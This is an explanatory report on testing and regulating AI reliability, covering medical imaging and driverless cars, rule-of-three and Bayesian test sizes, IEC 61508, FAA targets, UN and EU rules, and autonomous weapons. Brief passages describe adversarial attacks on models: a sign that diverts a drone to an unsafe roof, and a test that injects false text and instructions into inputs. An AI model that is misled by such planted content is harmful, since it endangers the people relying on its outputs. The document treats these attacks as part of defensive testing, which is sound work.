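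This works only for kinds of scene that somebody has listed, and only if the 3,000 examples are varied enough to represent real ones. Pan and colleagues recommend deliberately corrupting inputs, adding bad weather and making tools fail, to find where performance starts to drop. Such stress tests are better at finding failures than at showing that none remain. Littlewood and Strigini explain why passing them proves less for software than for a bridge. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so a tester can't find its limits by increasing a single stress. The vision-language models that changed their answers when a picture moved by a few pixels are a modern example.

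A simulator can produce rare scenes in any quantity without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure on the road. But people caused these crashes, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that people seldom make, such as failing to recognise a closed lane.

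Simulated driving can reveal only the failures that the simulator can reproduce, however many miles it covers. Developers can test the simulator by recreating known incidents from the road. If it reproduces all 30 incidents in a test, it could still miss up to 10% of similar incidents, according to the rule of three. Any claim based on simulated miles should allow for those misses.

### Silent trials and staged release

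A hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the software reads real patients' films as they arrive but doesn't affect their care. The software stores its answers where no doctor can see them, and the hospital later compares them with the final diagnoses. At 1,000 films a day, the trial would cover 30,000 in a month. It tests the software on the hospital's own patients and scanners, and the radiologists' diagnoses stay free of automation bias. But it can't show how doctors will respond to the answers. Silent trials are also less informative for driving software, because a person is steering, so the software never has to recover from its own mistakes.

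After that, further evidence has to come from using the system. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Pan and colleagues would limit early use to tasks in which a person confirms the result.

Testing a system in stages limits the harm if it is worse than expected. Suppose a hospital starts with 300 films, has a radiologist check every answer, and ends the trial at the first serious error. This would stop 95% of systems that average one such error per 100 films. The next stage might apply the same rule to 3,000 films, which would stop 95% of systems that average one per 1,000, but also about a quarter of those that average only one per 10,000. Later stages therefore need to allow a few errors to avoid rejecting the more reliable systems.

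The hospital should fix that number in advance. If staff can extend a disappointing trial until the figures improve, a poor system will eventually pass by chance. The rule should also depend on events that happen often enough to reveal a problem early. A robotaxi company that stopped only after a death would learn of a problem much too late, so it should also stop for warning signs, such as a car entering a closed lane.

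### Incident reports

Once a system is in wide use, incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody tested for. They can't establish a failure rate unless someone also records how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues regard reports without that figure as useful only for classifying causes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators similarly advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

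Crash counts can also change because reporting rules change. A revised federal reporting order took effect after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). An analyst who compares crash totals from before and after that date has to check that both totals include the same types of events.

### Conservative use of prior evidence

Assessors consider a system's design, its simulations and its developer's record as well as its test results. This other evidence affects how much testing seems necessary, and Bayesian methods allow an assessor to include it. The danger is that the conclusion will depend mostly on the assessor's prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after only 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor would essentially have to believe already that the median time to failure was a million hours in order to claim it.

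Researchers at City, University of London, later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states as little prior belief as possible. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 cases, and make no claim about the other 10%. The method then uses whichever prior belief consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result. This worst-case prior places the remaining 10% of probability just above the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because a system with that rate is unacceptable but more likely to pass the test than one that fails more often.

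For 95% confidence at the end, the number of clean cases needed is

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (b − ε)

Here b is the failure rate to rule out, ε is the lower rate in the assessor's prior statement, and θ is the confidence in that statement. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The table uses 1 in 10,000 for b and 1 in 100,000 for ε.

| Prior confidence | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
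| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 30,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system meets the reliability target needs just as many. Prior confidence of 90% cuts the number by almost three-quarters, and at 95% no tests are needed, because the assessor has already assumed what they were meant to show.

The argument therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. The developer's record is weak support for it. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees n projects, all successful, should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight comparable projects, each with proof that it met the target, and few AI developers have even one such project.

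### Predicting failures case by case

All these methods estimate how often a system fails, but not on which cases. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to predict which questions a language model will get wrong. They used 18 scales to rate what each question demands, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, and tested how each model's success varied with those demands. They could then use a new question's ratings to predict whether a particular model would answer it correctly. These predictions held up better on unfamiliar kinds of task than predictions made directly from the question's text. Unlike a model's stated confidence, they are available before the model runs.

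That work covered text. For an X-ray, the ratings would have to include how faint the abnormality is, which somebody can rate only after finding it. Features known in advance, such as the patient's age, the scanner and the sharpness of the image, are easier to use but probably explain fewer of the errors.

A predictor also needs its own testing. If it marks 80% of films as safe for the system to read alone, showing that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of those films still requires testing it on 30,000 of them without a failure. The system is more likely to pass, though, because the predictor has removed many of the films that the system would have misread.

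## Standards and rules that a system must meet before deployment

Testing can estimate an upper bound on how often a system fails, but someone still has to decide how low that bound must be. Designers of chemical plants and aircraft have worked to numerical limits for decades, while the rules for AI mostly don't set any.

### Integrity levels and the billion-hour target

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) on two scales, one for equipment that acts rarely and one for equipment that acts all the time. A valve that shuts off gas when pressure gets too high may act less than once a year, so its limit is a probability of failure per demand. A controller that keeps a machine below a safe speed runs continuously, so its limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, publishes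 the on-demand limits in the middle column.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

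The per-demand and per-hour scales match for equipment that acts about once a year. A valve that is needed once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands has an average of one dangerous failure every 88 million hours, which is close to the SIL 4 limit for continuous use.

The on-demand and per-hour scales give very different impressions of a busy AI system. System B, the imaginary X-ray reader, gets 100 of its 1,000 daily films wrong. This 10% error rate only just misses SIL 1 on the on-demand scale. On the per-hour scale, B makes about four errors an hour, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If every error were dangerous, B's failure rate would be about 400,000 times the limit. A supplier who quotes the on-demand figure for a system that works all day makes it look far closer to the standard than it is.

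In aviation, the allowed probability of a failure falls as its potential harm grows. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, about once in 100,000 flight hours; a hazardous failure, which may kill a few people, about once in 10 million; and a catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths, about once in a billion.

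The billion-hour figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure and comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one such accident per 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the target equally among them.

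In addition to a low calculated failure rate, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It will not accept even a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Why the arithmetic needs a list of failures

Suppose an aircraft has a main device and a backup, and losing both would be catastrophic. The backup has already failed unnoticed on one flight in 1,000, and the main device fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, both devices are out once in a billion hours. This calculation requires a list of the ways each part can fail, a rate for each from past use, and evidence that the parts don't fail together. Engineers can supply all three for a relay, which sticks open or closed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) likewise applies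 its arithmetic to random hardware failures.

When a neural network classifies a melanoma as harmless, it is using the same weights that gave the right answer for the previous patient. The error comes from the combination of this image and what the network learned, not from a broken part, so the error rate depends on which images the network receives.

Engineers can list the ways even a complex system can fail. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can go wrong in only three ways that matter to the crew: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict windshear. An AI system that reads X-rays has a similarly short list, which includes a false alarm, a false all-clear and no report. A hospital can rank these failures by severity, as aviation does, but it lacks a rate for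 each one that will still hold after a new scanner arrives or the mix of patients changes.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it allows aircraft manufacturers to rely on "development assurance", with stricter control of requirements, design and checking where a failure would do more harm. This works for conventional software because engineers can trace each part of the program to a written requirement, but the individual weights in a neural network have no such requirements.

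### What governs AI systems now

| Rule | Status | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, faults in vehicle electronics | 2018 edition, voluntary | Hardware failure rates only |
| ISO 21448, vehicle hazards without a fault | Published 2022, voluntary | None; the developer sets one |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in vehicles | Published December 2024, voluntary | None |
| UL 4600, safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition 2023, voluntary | None |
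| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Not yet in force in December 2026 | None overall |
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles | In force since 2022, amended since | An indicative death rate, and limits for some manoeuvres |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Final on planned updates (2024); draft on the full life cycle (January 2025) | None |
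| European aviation rules for AI | Proposed November 2025 | None for the AI model itself |
| US Directive 3000.09, autonomy in weapons | Reissued January 2023 | None |

ISO 26262 grades each vehicle hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. For the top grade, dangerous random hardware failures may occur at most about once in 100 million hours. A driverless car has no driver to control the hazard, so its functions tend to get high grades.

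ISO 21448 covers cases which that standard does not, where every part works but the car still misreads something such as a police officer's signal. It has developers search for the conditions that trigger a wrong response, reduce the known dangerous ones, and argue that few unknown ones remain. It addresses failures such as Waymo cars driving into closed lanes, but each developer chooses its own limit on the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to trained models and their data. A broader guide, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, covers cars that drive themselves with or without a person ready to take over.

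UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For closed lanes, the main claim might be that the car doesn't endanger road workers. Supporting claims would be that it recognises cones and patrol cars, slows down when it may already be inside a closure, and receives notice of planned works. Each claim needs evidence, such as staged tests. This structure makes gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer could ask what happens when police close a lane without notice, and the developer would have to add evidence or restrict where the car drives.

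The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on how well an independent assessor tries to refute it.

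### The UN and EU rules on driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, one for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one under a separate agreement that includes the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, credible test methods, data recorders and monitoring after deployment. Their cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

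Regulation No. 185, the set of rules based on mutual recognition, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN chose a safety case over any single performance figure. Japan's delegate made the same point in March, saying that the drafts rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A proposed amendment to the guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent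 and careful" driver standard and would not presume any approach better than another.

This leaves open whether an assessor should compare the car with a competent driver scene by scene or across all its driving. A car that drives past cones into a closed lane fails the first comparison, because a competent driver wouldn't do that, but it may pass the second. The working group's agenda for 7–11 December 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes how to assess this standard. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

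The EU already approves some driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles in set areas or on fixed routes, and automated parking. A footnote in the 2022 text suggests a ceiling of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the rate for American drivers that RAND used. The ceiling is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable transport with human drivers.

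The regulation is much stricter about manoeuvres that physics can describe. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above

t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the car's braking rate of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds the car takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, t is 1.64 seconds. The limit applies in all weather, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

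There is no such formula for recognising a closed lane. The regulation requires a car to detect and respond "appropriately" to things such as road works and police officers but sets no numerical threshold, so the rules are least precise for the failures that are hardest to foresee.

### Article 15, medical devices and aircraft

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples.

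The deadline for these duties was August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a week beforehand, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems for high-risk uses such as biometrics and law enforcement, including matching a suspect's face, must now comply by 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

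Article 15 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft, which have their own EU laws. Under the new regulation, it also no longer applies directly to machinery, including industrial robots. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

An exemption for existing products could matter more than the delay. If a company has sold at least one unit of an X-ray reader before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This avoids withdrawing useful tools at the deadline, but it gives the company a reason not to fix a serious weakness, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the Act.

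In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no general accuracy threshold. Under its 2024 guidance, developers can submit a plan for future updates, including how they will test each one, and then make those updates without a new application. Its draft guidance on the full life cycle of AI devices recommends reporting performance for different groups of patients and planning for monitoring after release. This guidance isn't binding, but the FDA will probably question companies that ignore it.

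The EU's aviation agency, EASA, published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and require evidence about training data, robustness and human oversight. The billion-hour target still applies to the aircraft's systems, so designers who use a neural network in a critical function will probably have to add conventional checks that can meet it.

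### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but most of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The military must also test them in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

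In February 2026, Anthropic, which supplied models to the US military, refused to lift its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

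Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, but did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, Amodei about reliability and the Pentagon about who should decide. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights, and that its own testing should settle whether a weapon works. Autonomy is also sometimes the only way to use a weapon, such as when an enemy jams the radio link to a drone. Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier who believes its product is unfit for a lethal use shouldn't have to sell it for that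 use, especially when the Pentagon can rewrite its policy requiring human judgment.

The published evidence favours Amodei on the narrower question of reliability. In Burbano and colleagues' simulation, a sign usually diverted a drone to an unsafe roof, and an enemy has every reason to make similar signs. The test used older models and a landing task, so it doesn't give a failure rate for choosing targets, but it is the kind of evidence that a buyer would need to overturn.

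Human supervision may not solve the problem either. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews were supervising a largely automated system and had little time to question its output.

### Three positions on acceptable risk

One view is that society should allow any system that does less harm than the average human. On this view, a death caused by software is no worse than one caused by a tired driver, and each year spent waiting for a near-perfect system adds avoidable deaths. Kalra and Groves modelled this choice for driverless cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most scenarios, introducing cars only 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were much better, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

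A second view is that systems should have to meet a fixed limit on failures. "Better than average" is a weak standard when the average includes drunk drivers, and it lets a company offset harm to one group with benefits to another. People who never agreed to the risk deserve a limit that applies to them. A fixed limit also gives engineers a target and regulators something to enforce, as it has in aviation, where numerical limits and fail-safe design have together produced an excellent record. Critics may object that rare failures take too long to measure, but supporters can reply that the public shouldn't bear the uncertainty if a company can't show that its system meets the limit.

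Others would allow only narrow uses and require the system to decline every case outside them, because unpredictable failures are worse than predictable ones. A system that handles easy cases well and declines the rest can be useful long before it is good at everything, and its permitted uses can grow with the evidence. Vara's software for clearing normal mammograms is certified for this kind of narrow use.

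Restricting a system to narrow uses depends on the system recognizing when it has reached its limits, which current models often don't, and on its being able to stop safely. Marvin Rausand notes in lecture slides for *System Reliability Theory* that some equipment is safe only while something continues to control it. An AI system that reads X-rays can hand a film to a radiologist at any time, but a self-driving car in the fast lane can't simply stop driving.

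Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 1,000 people each year, ten of them road workers. Driverless cars would injure only 200, but 40 of those would be road workers because the cars sometimes enter closed lanes. If all the closures are on freeways, where a tenth of the other injuries occur, the city could keep driverless cars off freeways and let people continue driving there.

| Serious injuries a year | Other people | Road workers | Total |
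|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers everywhere | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Driverless cars except on freeways | 243 | 10 | 253 |

Someone who wants the fewest injuries would choose driverless cars everywhere. A limit of 500 total injuries would also allow this, but a rule that no group may be worse off than before would forbid it, because road workers' injuries would quadruple. The freeway ban satisfies that rule, and a supporter of narrow uses would also choose it, but it would lead to 53 more injuries a year than full deployment.

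The ban seems the better choice while the company works on the fault. Its drawbacks are temporary, and road workers rely on drivers noticing cones to keep them safe. California's regulator did much the same in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep driving on city streets.

The answer changes if closures can't be separated from the rest of the network. If half of them are on city streets, the ban still leaves 25 road workers injured a year, two and a half times as many as before. To meet the per-group limit, the city would have to ban the cars completely, which would prevent 30 injuries to road workers but lead to 830 more among other people. That makes the limit very hard to defend. The city would do better to admit the cars, require the company to pay for barriers and warning transmitters at road works, and set a date by which the excess injuries to road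 workers must end.

Fixed ceilings on risk are most useful for deciding where a system may operate, and comparisons with human performance are most useful for deciding whether a ban does more harm than good. The EU's regulation on automated driving uses both. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human drivers and suggests a ceiling on deaths. It also requires the car to stop safely when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions.

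### A requirement list for multimodal systems

Most of the rules let developers choose the tests, so their choices matter. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 50 medical AI models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because it is usually unclear how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% of the models had been tested on data from other hospitals, and 5.9% on data chosen to differ from the training set.

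One proposal is for developers to write a specification for each task, listing the problems they expect in use, and turn every item into a few measurable tests. For a model that drafts MRI reports, the example specification includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image artefacts, up to 15 turns of conversation, typing errors, and images that aren't MRI scans. The model is allowed to refuse a scan of very poor quality. Testing against a specification is more realistic than looking only for the smallest pixel change that flips an answer, and takes less work than trying to cover every possible input.

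The example leaves out several failures particular to multimodal systems. It has no test in which the image is missing, a note contradicts the scan, or the same case is run twice. The table below adds these tests, and its last two columns show what the performance requirements of the EU's driverless-vehicle regulation and Article 15 of the AI Act already cover.

| Requirement | Test | EU driving rules | Article 15 |
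|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on each input | Remove or swap one input at a time and count unchanged answers | No | No |
| Conflict between inputs | Pair inputs that disagree and count how often the system reports it | Indirectly | Partly |
| Loss of an input | Blank, freeze, blur or misalign each sensor | Yes | Partly |
| Repeatability | Run each case several times and reword the request | No | Partly |
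| Distribution shift | Report errors by site, device and group, including rare conditions | Yes, at operating limits | Partly |
| Deception | Add false text, instructions and altered pixels | Hacking only | Yes |
| Abstention | Measure errors among accepted answers and the share of cases declined | Yes, by a safe stop | Optional |
| Monitoring after updates | Rerun fixed cases after each change and recheck a random sample | Yes | In other articles |

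The judgements that a rule partly covers an item are debatable. For example, Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently" throughout their life, but a model can keep the same average accuracy for years while giving different answers to the same patient. The article also mentions "inconsistencies" but doesn't require the system to report when an X-ray and a note conflict. Even a "yes" means only that the rule imposes a duty, and neither law sets a general pass mark for any of the eight items.

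The clearest gap is that neither law requires a developer to show that an answer depends on the image, although this is one of the cheapest tests to run. If a hospital sends 300 requests with no film attached and gets no invented reports, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the system invents reports for fewer than about 1% of such requests.

Pass marks, like confidence thresholds, should reflect the harm from each error. A hospital should limit needless refusals as well as errors, because Ahmed and colleagues' models declined more good images once they had learned to reject bad ones.

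A system that meets each requirement separately may still fail when several problems occur at once. For example, a blurred film from a scanner installed last week may arrive with a note that names the wrong lung. Eight requirements give 28 possible pairs, which is too many to test thoroughly, but a radiology department will know which pairs occur on a busy night.

The update requirement works only if the buyer knows when the system has been updated. The EU's driving regulation requires each version of a car's software to have an identifier, and the car's data recorder must show which version was running at the time of an incident. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet may have no equivalent way to tell, so its contract should guarantee a fixed version, notice before any change, and the hospital's right to rerun its own tests before a new version reads a patient's film.
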